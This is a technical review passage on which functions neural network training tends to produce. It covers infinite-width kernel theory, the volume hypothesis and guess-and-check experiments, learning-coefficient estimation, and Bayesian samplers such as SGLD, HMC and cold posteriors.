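Training changes $f$ but not $\delta$. In the two-weight example, adding $\delta$ means adding $r\,x_2$ to the output, where $r$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and then stays fixed. The effective second weight is $w_2+r$, which starts from a standard normal distribution even though $w_2$ starts at 0. This raises the variance of the trained answer from 0.25 to the correct 0.5.

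He et al. proved that in the infinite-width limit, each trained network is an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $\Theta$. For noisy data, they add noise to the desired outputs and penalise movement away from the starting weights, as in the linear case. Their training procedure is designed to converge on a known distribution. The user chooses the architecture and the variances of the starting weights, which determine $\Theta$, and can then calculate the distribution of trained functions before training any network. The extra function adds very little computation.

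On average, the modified networks give the same answers as ordinary ones, but their answers vary at least as much from one network to another. On a toy problem with 20 training points and networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, He and colleagues found that only the modified ensemble, of those they compared, had the spread of the exact posterior. Ordinary ensembles were overconfident away from the training data.

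The results on larger problems were more mixed. When He and colleagues trained ensembles to predict flight delays from the first 700,000 records of 2008, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the records that followed but better on data from later in the year. On handwritten digits, the modified ensembles had about 0.2 per cent more errors but were much less confident when shown letters. The modification made no clear difference to overconfidence when ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 were shown photographs of house numbers.

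The proof by Lee and colleagues does not cover the penalty for moving away from the start, which changes the course of training. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) proves that wide networks still behave linearly with the penalty. It also shows how to shift a network's outputs so that every run converges to the posterior mean, whatever the seed. For some purposes, removing the randomness in this way may be more useful than knowing its distribution. In the two-weight example without noise, starting every run at (0, 0) also makes them all converge to the posterior mean, (0.5, 0.5).

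### Features barely change

These results hold in the infinite-width limit, where the hidden layers learn almost nothing. Lee and colleagues showed that the individual weights and the signals inside the network change by a vanishing amount, even though many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The features, or patterns that hidden neurons respond to, are essentially the random ones the network started with. The kernel is also fixed before training, so the network cannot learn from the data which inputs to treat as similar. Researchers call this lazy training.

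Random features sometimes work as well as learned ones. Lee and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which infinitely wide networks matched or outperformed finite ones for many fully connected architectures. Finite networks did better for one kind of convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns.

Networks in practice learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this is because they have finite width and developers train them with larger learning rates than the theory allows. The exact distribution is therefore least reliable for the networks that learn the most about their data.

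### How wide is wide enough?

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, calculated how far a trained network of finite width can be from the limit. They measured the gap between two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is small if we can turn one distribution into the other by moving probability only a short way. For a network with $n$ neurons in a single hidden layer, they proved that at any training time $t$,

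$$W_2^2\big(f_t(x),G_t(x)\big)=O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the network's output for a test input and $G_t(x)$ is the Gaussian approximation. The distance itself is the square root of this quantity. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons therefore reduces the bound on the distance by a factor of about eight.

The bound remains valid for training times that grow as a power of the width. But the theorem requires a bounded activation function with a smooth enough slope, which excludes ReLU. It also requires a network that is very wide compared with its dataset. If the inputs and desired outputs are typically around 1 in size, the required width grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of training examples, so a thousand examples would require more than a billion neurons. This width requirement is probably far too pessimistic, since Lee and colleagues found good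 agreement with 8,192 neurons and 128 examples. Even for untrained networks, researchers know less about the speed of convergence than about the limit, according to *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026).

A simple correction replaces the infinite-width kernel with the actual network's kernel at its random start. Lee and colleagues found that this predicted the training of finite networks more accurately. In their measurements on networks of width $n$, the kernel changed during training roughly in proportion to $1/n$, while the starting kernel differed from its infinite-width limit by about $1/\sqrt n$. At large widths, most of the error therefore comes from the random start, and we can measure this part before training.

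Training a linear model also avoids the width requirement. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) replace a trained network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. They add random noise to those parameters, train the linear model from there, and repeat with new noise. This is sample-then-optimise again, so under the squared-error loss the results are exact samples from a Gaussian process at any width, provided the original network has enough parameters for the linear model to fit every example independently. The samples remain exact with minibatches if the learning rate is small enough, because minibatch noise vanishes when the linear model fits the data perfectly.

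The kernel in this method reflects features that the original network learned. On handwritten digits, the method was about as good at recognising unfamiliar images as an ensemble of separately trained networks, and took 106 seconds instead of 2,845. The proof does not cover the cross-entropy loss, though Wilson and colleagues report good results with it. The known distribution also describes only the linear models around one trained network, not how likely the first training run was to produce that network.

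### Limits in which features change

Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. Simon and colleagues explain that whether they do depends on how quickly we shrink the starting weights as the network gets wider. If the initial output is small enough, the hidden layers have to change substantially for the network to fit its data.

To get this behaviour in deep networks, Yang and Hu proposed the maximal-update parameterisation (μP), which specifies how each layer's initial weight size and learning rate should change with width. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) explains that essentially only one of a broad family of such rules gives as much feature learning as possible while keeping training stable. Developers can also use μP to tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a larger one.

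The mathematics is much harder than in the lazy case, because the kernels change as the network learns. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) describes networks that train on one task and then on another. In the infinite-width limit, the kernels evolve independently of the random initialisation, and a closed set of equations determines the network's predictions. These equations are so complex that the paper studies simpler settings to understand them.

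If the predictions no longer depend on the random start, every seed should lead to the same function in this infinite-width limit, so the distribution over functions is a single point. Researchers would need finite-width corrections to predict how much real networks differ between seeds.

*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some scalings that work for shallow networks make the signals or gradients vanish in very deep ones. It proposes limiting equations for a simple kind of residual network, in which each layer adds a small change to its input. The main difficulty is that training uses the same weights to compute the output and the gradient, which makes the two calculations statistically dependent.

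## Are solutions that fill more parameter space reached more often?

The exact results hold for linear models and infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks, many researchers have tested a simpler prediction, the volume hypothesis. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Under the hypothesis, when several functions fit the training data equally well, training finds each one roughly in proportion to its share of parameter space. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) made an early conjecture of this kind, that the shape of the loss landscape leads training to good minima regardless of the optimiser.

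A function's volume usually means the probability that random starting weights compute it. If we keep only the weights that fit the training data, the volumes become posterior probabilities, with the distribution of starting weights as the prior.

A classifier with two weights shows how volume and training can differ. Suppose it labels an input positive if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$, and the training data are (1, 0), which is positive, and (0, 1), which is negative. Any weights with $w_1>0$ and $w_2<0$ fit the data. Their directions span 90 degrees, and for 63.4 of those degrees the classifier labels the new input (2, 1) positive. If the starting weights are independent standard normal draws, every direction is equally likely, so weights that label (2, 1) positive make up 70 per cent of the volume that fits the data.

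We now train the classifier by gradient flow with the loss $e^{-w_1}+e^{w_2}$. If we stop each run as soon as it classifies both examples correctly, only 55 per cent of the runs output "positive", because many of them stop at the edge of the fitting region. If we let the runs continue, all of them eventually output "positive", because the weights approach the maximum-margin solution, where $w_1=-w_2$. In both cases, volume correctly predicts which output is more common, but not how often it occurs.

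### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated both probabilities for the same functions. They identified each function by its answers on a small test set, so that the same function could turn up more than once. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd. The test set had 100 images, so there were $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible patterns of answers.

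They trained the network with SGD a million times from random starting weights, stopped each run after the first pass with perfect training accuracy, and counted how often each pattern of test answers appeared. They could not estimate the volumes by drawing random weights, because almost no draw would fit 10,000 images. Instead, they used the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks, conditioned it on the training labels, and drew a million sets of test answers from it.

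The same few dozen patterns accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two methods usually gave each of these patterns probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The two samples shared 913 patterns, which covered 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian process draws. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

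Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and with Adam and three other optimisers. The match was less close with the cross-entropy loss, perhaps because estimating the volumes then required a further approximation.

The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. SGD's test error rose to 13.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. The patterns that both methods found covered 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of the SGD runs. They think volume dominates only if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, and noisy labels shrink the differences. Volume also can't explain the effect of training settings. When they trained with Adam and increased the minibatch size from 32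 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, although the volumes stayed the same.

The close match is less surprising than $10^{30}$ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, as Jordan later did for CIFAR-10. The probability of a pattern of errors is then roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities, one per image. Two methods that misclassify each image about equally often will therefore give each pattern a similar probability. So the experiment shows that SGD and random sampling tend to misclassify the same images, which is still a substantial result.

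The volumes are also those of an infinitely wide network, which doesn't sample from this posterior when all its layers are trained. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the tangent kernel theory too. The patterns from that theory covered only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs, so the posterior was the better predictor. They suspect that the theory matched SGD less well because it assumes an infinitely small learning rate.

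### Guessing weights until the data are fitted

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis on finite networks. They first used SGD with a "poisoned" loss to find networks that fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples, which showed that bad solutions exist. They then trained networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, draws weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network classifies every training example correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD, which suggested that SGD's bias is a secondary influence on generalisation.

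*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a theoretical reason to expect guessed networks to generalise. If random weights compute the true function with probability $p$, guess and check needs at most $1/p$ draws on average, so in effect it chooses from about $1/p$ functions. By a standard theorem, its error on new data is at most about $\ln(1/p)$ divided by the number of training examples. If $p$ were $10^{-30}$ and there were 10,000 examples, the error would be below about 1 per cent. The argument requires the true function to have a large enough volume, which is plausible if the function is simple.

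Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison between SGD and guess and check, because the result depends on the size of the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNet networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average accuracy on the test images was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change.

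The scale of the weights has no effect on guess and check because multiplying all the weights in a layer of LeNet by a positive number doesn't change which class the network chooses. It does affect SGD, because the gradient of the loss is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the correct class's lead in score. This is 0.27 for a lead of 1 but 0.000000002 for a lead of 20. With large weights the leads are large as soon as the answers are right, so SGD practically stops there. Similarly, runs of the two-weight classifier that stop at once give a different answer from runs that continue.

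Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly, and SGD improved nearly all of them. So in their experiments, typical networks that fit the data are worse than the ones SGD finds, and the good ones occupy a small part of the parameter space that fits the data.

Making the networks wider improved SGD but had little effect on guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and either made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm of depth from the architecture, though they limit the claim about depth to small training sets. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) agrees with them about width but not about depth. It studies matrix factorisation, in which the "network" is a product of matrices, and proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the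 matrices are wide and holds when there are many of them.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) interprets the guessing experiment differently. It reports that guess and check still works with a squared-error loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. How much parameter space each function fills therefore seems to depend on how the architecture turns parameters into functions, while the loss only removes the functions that don't fit the data.

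### Larger training sets

Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training images. Guessing two-class labels by coin flip would get all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion. Other researchers have used methods from physics to estimate volumes for larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) found that in many models, most of the low-loss volume consists of parameter settings that generalise at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD. In one of its examples, the effect disappeared in wide networks.

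Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes, and used networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, so that a volume is simply a number of settings. To estimate these numbers, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It walks through parameter space by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate $g(A,Q)$ of how many settings have training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. It accepts a move to new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$ with probability

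$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

and increases the estimate for wherever it is after each step. Common combinations therefore become less and less attractive, and the walk is pushed toward rare ones. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts, and further rounds with smaller increases refine them. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

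The table shows test accuracy in per cent for their smallest network on MNIST. The figure for random networks is the most common accuracy among those that fit the training data perfectly.

| Training images | Random networks | Gradient descent, whole dataset | SGD, minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

The advantage of gradient training was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures, on both MNIST and a set of clothing pictures. Pakman and colleagues infer that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows.

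The trend is weaker than this suggests. Between 300 and 600 images, the advantage of SGD grew in three of the six cases. The gap in accuracy also tends to shrink with more images simply because both methods make fewer errors. On MNIST, the random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, though this ratio fell on the clothing pictures. Even at 600 images, SGD was better in every case, by 5 to 14 percentage points. These experiments also provide little evidence about how volume affects ordinary networks, whose weights can vary continuously.

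### The volume around one trained network

Neither guessing nor the Wang–Landau algorithm is practical for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network instead and measure how much space around it contains networks that behave almost identically. They pick a random direction, move the parameters that way, and find the distance at which the outputs differ from the original's by more than a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually 0.01. If $r(u)$ is this distance in direction $u$ and there are $N$ parameters, the volume is

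$$V=\frac{A_N}{N}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(u)^N\big]$$

where $A_N$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in $N$ dimensions. In some directions the behaviour never changes, for example along weights attached to a pixel that is always blank, so the volume can be infinite. They therefore weight each point by its probability under the distribution of starting weights, which turns the volume into the probability of drawing such a network at random.

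The average in the formula is correct over infinitely many directions, but any practical sample nearly always gives too small a volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 10. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary. Nearly every measured distance is about 1.4, whereas a sphere of the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about $10^{350}$. The rest of the volume lies in rare directions that a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly miss.

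To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and then correct for this. They identify these directions from the averages of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. The probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$, so a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. They can therefore compare different versions of the method without knowing the true volume.

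The estimated probability that random starting weights would behave like the trained Pythia 31M, an open language model with 31 million parameters, is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. It isn't known how close this estimate is to the true value. An error of one part in a million in the exponent would change the probability by a factor of $10^{360}$, so the method can't compare the probabilities of two language models that training might produce.

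It can still detect large differences. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a poisoned version that also fitted the training data but did badly on other images. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. But its volume was larger for much of the training, and fell below the ordinary network's only at about the time it began to overfit.

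The volume around one network is also only part of the volume that its function or behaviour occupies. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that good solutions could dominate even if each minimum is small, as long as there are many of them.

Scherlis and Belrose also separate the contribution of volume from everything else that training does. For two regions $A$ and $B$ that both have a low training loss,

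$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\ln\frac{\bar f_A}{\bar f_B}$$

where $P$ is the probability that training ends in a region, $\mu_0$ is the probability that it starts there, and $\bar f$ is the factor by which training multiplies the region's probability. A moderate version of the volume hypothesis is that the first term on the right is larger than the second. For the two-weight classifier, if we stop the runs at once and let $A$ be the answer "positive", the first term is 0.87 and the second is −0.67, so volume only just dominates.

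### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Solutions rarely have exactly the same loss, so we also need to know how much extra loss a larger volume can make up for. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, answers this for the posterior. It describes the volume near a solution by how quickly it shrinks. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most $c$ above the minimum. For small $c$,

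$$V(c)\approx k\,c^{\lambda}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

With one parameter and the loss $w^2$, the allowed range of $w$ is proportional to $c^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With the flatter loss $w^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4. When $c$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range shrinks by a factor of 100 for $w^2$ but only 10 for $w^4$. If the loss has $N$ parameters and rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, $\lambda=N/2$. The earlier loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ has two parameters, but at each minimum it rises in one direction and is flat along the other, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. Neural networks have many such flat directions. A solution with a lower $\lambda$ is simpler in the sense that its parameters can be less precise.

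After $n$ training examples, the posterior density is proportional to the prior times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the average loss per example. Parameters whose loss is more than a few times $1/n$ above the minimum add little to the total, so the posterior weight of a solution is about $e^{-nL}V(1/n)$, with $L$ now the loss at the minimum. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this weight. Without the constant and smaller corrections, it is

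$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\ln n$$

The term $nL$ is the total loss over all the examples, so each new example adds to the penalty for a worse fit. The term $\lambda\ln n$ is the penalty for needing precise parameters. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on parameters with less error, and solutions with a high $\lambda$ lose volume faster. But $\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$, so fit eventually matters more than simplicity.

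Suppose that a simple solution has a loss that is higher by 0.01 and a $\lambda$ that is lower by 20. Its free energy minus that of the complex solution is

$$0.01\,n-20\ln n$$

With 10,000 examples this is 100 − 184 = −84, so the simple solution's posterior probability is higher by a factor of $e^{84}$, or about $10^{37}$. The two terms are equal at about 19,800 examples. At 19,000 examples the simple solution is about a thousand times more probable, but at 21,000 the complex one is more than 50,000 times more probable. The omitted constants can move the crossover point. If the simple solution's $k$ were larger by a factor of $10^{10}$, the crossover would come about 2,500 examples later.

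For a language model, the complexity term may be small compared with the loss. If we treat a trillion training tokens as a trillion examples, $\ln n$ is about 28, and a solution whose $\lambda$ is lower by a million can make up for only about 0.00003 of extra loss per token. Energy Conserving Descent has a setting, the concentration exponent, that controls how strongly it favours low loss over volume.

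### Estimating the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate $V(c)$ for a large network, but there is an indirect way to measure $\lambda$. Suppose we draw parameters near a trained solution $w^*$ with a density proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, where $\beta$ is a positive number that we choose. Since $V(c)$ grows like $c^\lambda$, the extra loss $c$ of these draws has a density proportional to $c^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta c}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so

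$$\lambda\approx n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big)$$

To estimate $\lambda$, we randomly perturb the parameters, measure the average rise in loss, and multiply it by $n\beta$. The usual choice is $\beta=1/\ln n$. With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.05 would give a $\lambda$ of about 54.

Scherlis and Belrose credit Lau and colleagues with the local learning coefficient. The usual estimators sample parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps. They also pull the samples toward $w^*$ to keep them from moving to other solutions.

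This becomes difficult in large networks:

- **Time.** The sampler has to run until it has explored the region around the solution, which takes many passes through the data. In nearly flat directions it moves slowly, and if it stops early, the estimate may be wrong.
- **The pull toward the solution.** If it is too strong, it makes flat directions look steep. If it is too weak, the sampler may leave the region.
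- **Unfinished training.** The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum. Large models usually stop before they reach one, and the sampler may then find a lower loss than it started with, which can even make the estimate negative.
- **Precision.** If two solutions both have a $\lambda$ of about 100,000, a difference of 20 is only 0.02 per cent.

Different ways of measuring volume can also disagree. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume shrank with the cutoff at a rate close to $N/2$, as it would in an ordinary bowl, whereas studies of the learning coefficient consistently find values below $N/2$. Scherlis and Belrose think the results differ either because they measured changes in behaviour instead of training loss or because they weighted the volume by the distribution of starting weights.

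### Does training follow the Bayesian order?

The free energy predicts that as the number of examples $n$ grows, the posterior will move from simple solutions to more complex and accurate ones. Training runs also seem to go from simple to complex, but this prediction doesn't describe them, because $n$ counts examples rather than training steps. A run that makes many passes through 30,000 examples has the same loss function throughout, and in the example above the posterior for that dataset favours the complex solution from the beginning. If SGD finds the simple solution first, we need some other explanation, such as how quickly the gradient leads to each one.

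In principle, SGD could sample basins in proportion to $e^{-F_n}$. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that posterior samples fall into basins in this proportion. SGD at the right noise level would do the same if its noise were uniform, but Chaudhari and Soatto found that SGD's noise is not uniform. Scherlis and Belrose add that even Langevin dynamics, which has the right kind of noise, would take unrealistically long to mix.

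They also give an example in which training without noise produces a different distribution from the posterior. The loss is quadratic, with curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and the parameters start from a standard normal distribution. After one unit of time under gradient flow, the variances are $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-8}$, a ratio of about 400. In a posterior with a nearly flat prior, the ratio would be 4. They therefore think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false. They find it more plausible that volume determines the odds of reaching each basin, even if it doesn't describe the distribution inside each one.

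The timing of training also makes that version doubtful. Frankle and Kwok found that training settles into a region early, when the loss is still high. The learning coefficient describes the shape of the very bottom of a basin, which SGD has not reached by then. Where training settles depends on which starting weights lead to each basin, and many starting points can lead to a basin even if its low-loss region is small. Mingard and colleagues argue that the size of the set of starting points and the size of the low-loss region should be correlated when volumes differ enormously, but they describe this argument as heuristic.

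The evidence from language models is indirect. Scherlis and Belrose measured saved copies of Pythia 31M and found that the volume dropped quickly early in training and then declined smoothly. This fits the idea that training moves from simple to complex solutions, but almost any theory would predict it, because a network that has learned more is harder to find by chance. A direct test would compare the volumes of several possible outcomes with how often different seeds reach them. Mingard and colleagues could do this because their networks repeated the same 100 answers many times. Language models with different seeds disagree on too many questions to repeat each other exactly, so researchers would have to group them by behaviour, such as which grammatical rule they follow, and estimate each group's total volume.

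Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour, which would give the probability that training produces it. Until someone does this, arguments that training will favour aligned or misaligned goals because those goals are simpler depend on an untested assumption about large models.

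## Can training sample from a distribution chosen in advance?

The distribution that SGD follows is hard to work out, partly because nobody designed it. Statisticians and physicists often choose a probability density first and then build a random process, called a sampler, that has this density as its stationary distribution. If the density is high where the loss is low, a sampler for a network's parameters is also a training algorithm. Its results follow the chosen distribution only if it runs for longer than its mixing time, which for a large network may take more computation than anyone has available.

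### Adding the right amount of noise

We can write any positive density as $e^{-U(\theta)}$, up to a constant factor. For the posterior, $U$ is the total loss over all $n$ training examples plus a term for the prior. The simplest sampler uses the Langevin update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\,\nabla U(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi_t$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is a list of fresh standard normal numbers, one per parameter. This is gradient descent with added noise. Unlike minibatch noise, the added noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point.

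To see why the noise must have this size, take one parameter and very small steps. The Fokker–Planck equation then has a constant noise strength of 1, and the density $\rho$ stops changing if

$$U'(\theta)\,\rho + \frac{d\rho}{d\theta} = 0$$

The slope of $e^{-U}$ is $-U'e^{-U}$, so the two terms cancel at every point when $\rho = e^{-U}$. With many parameters, the same cancellation happens in each direction. If the noise had variance $2hT$ instead of $2h$, the stationary density would be $e^{-U/T}$, so more noise flattens the distribution.

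The cancellation is exact only for infinitely small steps. Suppose that $U=\tfrac12k\theta^2$, so the variance should be $1/k$. By the same calculation as for SGD around one minimum, real steps give a variance of

$$\frac{1}{k\,(1-hk/2)}$$

With $hk=0.1$, this is about 5 per cent too large. A Metropolis test removes the error by treating each step as a proposal and rejecting some proposals, with probabilities that keep the target exactly stationary. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, explain that many samplers for neural networks omit this test because the errors grow with the number of parameters, so the steps have to shrink for enough proposals to be accepted.

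The Langevin update also needs the gradient over the whole dataset. In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which uses minibatch gradients and adds the Langevin noise. If the estimated gradient has variance $S$, the minibatch adds variance $h^2S$ at each step and the Langevin noise adds $2h$. The minibatch noise therefore becomes negligible relative to the Langevin noise as $h$ shrinks.

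However, small steps make the sampler slow. With 50,000 examples, minibatches of 100, and single-example gradients with variance 1, $S$ is 25 million, because the gradient of $U$ is a sum over all the examples. To keep the minibatch noise at 1 per cent of the Langevin noise, $h$ must be $8\times10^{-10}$. If the average loss has curvature 1 in some direction, the sampler needs 25,000 steps, or 50 passes through the data, to shrink its initial distance from the minimum to about a third. If the curvature is 0.0001, it needs 500,000 passes (ignoring the prior).

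Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a version with momentum $m$:

$$d\theta = m\,dt,\qquad dm = -\nabla U\,dt-\gamma m\,dt+\sqrt{2\gamma T}\,dW$$

Friction, with strength $\gamma$, removes energy from the motion, and the noise $dW$ puts it back. The stationary density of $\theta$ is $e^{-U/T}$ for any positive $\gamma$, though $\gamma$ affects how quickly the process reaches it. If $T$ is zero, the basic version of the algorithm is ordinary SGD with momentum.

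### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves without friction. It treats the parameters as the position of a particle with momentum $\Pi$ and energy

$$H(\theta,\Pi)=U(\theta)+\tfrac12\lVert\Pi\rVert^2$$

The joint density $e^{-H}$ is the product of $e^{-U}$ and a bell curve for the momentum, so the positions alone follow $e^{-U}$. The algorithm draws a random momentum, follows the motion for a while, and uses the final position as a proposal for a Metropolis test.

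The motion conserves energy, so HMC has to keep drawing new momenta. If $U=\tfrac12\theta^2$ and the particle starts at rest at $\theta=1$, it swings between −1 and 1, although 32 per cent of the target's probability lies outside that range. A new momentum changes the energy and lets the particle travel further. In this example the pair $(\theta,\Pi)$ moves around a circle, and after a quarter turn the position equals the starting momentum. HMC drew that momentum from a standard normal distribution, so the new position is an exact sample from the target and doesn't depend on the old one.

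In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used this quarter-turn rule to set the length of each HMC trajectory. They wanted the most accurate posterior samples possible, however much computation that took, and ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. For a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, each proposal took 70,248 gradient steps, and each step used every image. They ran three chains (independent runs of the sampler) and kept 240 samples from each. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

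The average prediction of the sampled networks was more accurate than that of 50 separately trained networks. But on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, the sampled networks did worse than the 50, and at high levels of corruption they did worse than a single network trained with SGD. Even a very good sample from the posterior may therefore lack properties a developer wants.

### Cold posteriors

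The sampler's user also has to choose the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to $T=1$, but Wenzel and colleagues found that "cold" posteriors, with $T$ below 1, often predict better. A ResNet-20 sampled at $T=1$ on CIFAR-10 did worse than ordinary SGD. Its accuracy improved markedly when $T$ fell below 0.1, and at $T=0.0001$ it was still better than SGD. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

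A temperature of 0.0001 is equivalent to counting every training example 10,000 times and raising the prior to the power 10,000, which is hard to justify if the model is right. Wenzel and colleagues checked whether errors in their sampler explained the better results at low temperatures. On artificial data generated from the model, the sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at $T=1$. They also found that earlier researchers had used low temperatures, in at least two cases by accident.

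Izmailov and colleagues disagreed that cold posteriors are needed. When they ran HMC on the same film-review network, $T=1$ gave better accuracy than any other temperature they tried. They also reran the earlier code and found that the effect on images disappeared without data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that the $T=1$ posterior gives augmented data too little weight, so the network underfits, and that a lower temperature corrects this.

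Other researchers attribute the effect to the model. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors greatly overestimate how often labels are wrong in datasets like CIFAR-10. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) describes a related proposal by Aitchison that the effect comes from the way people curate datasets, which the usual model leaves out. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work suggesting that the effect depends on the architecture and that data augmentation doesn't explain it for every model. The effect also appears in reinforcement learning. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on simplified Atari games, with 50 seeds each, and found that play was clearly better at lower temperatures.

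Researchers disagree about which target is best, but all of these targets are known distributions. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. But a low temperature makes sampling harder, because it scales up every barrier in $U/T$.

### Samplers that keep the energy fixed

HMC needs random changes of energy because its target covers many energy levels. Robnik, De Luca and colleagues (2022), in *Microcanonical Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, found a way to avoid this. They design the energy function so that a particle with one fixed energy still visits positions in the right proportions. ("Microcanonical" is the physicists' word for a system with fixed energy.)

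If the particle visits all states of energy $E$ evenly, the density of its positions in $d$ dimensions is

$$p(\theta)\propto\int\delta\big(H(\theta,\Pi)-E\big)\,d\Pi\;\propto\;\frac{\lVert\Pi\rVert^{d-1}}{\text{speed at }\theta}$$

At each position, the energy fixes the size of the momentum but not its direction, so the possible momenta form a sphere whose area is proportional to $\lVert\Pi\rVert^{d-1}$. The density also depends on speed, because a fast particle spends less time at each position.

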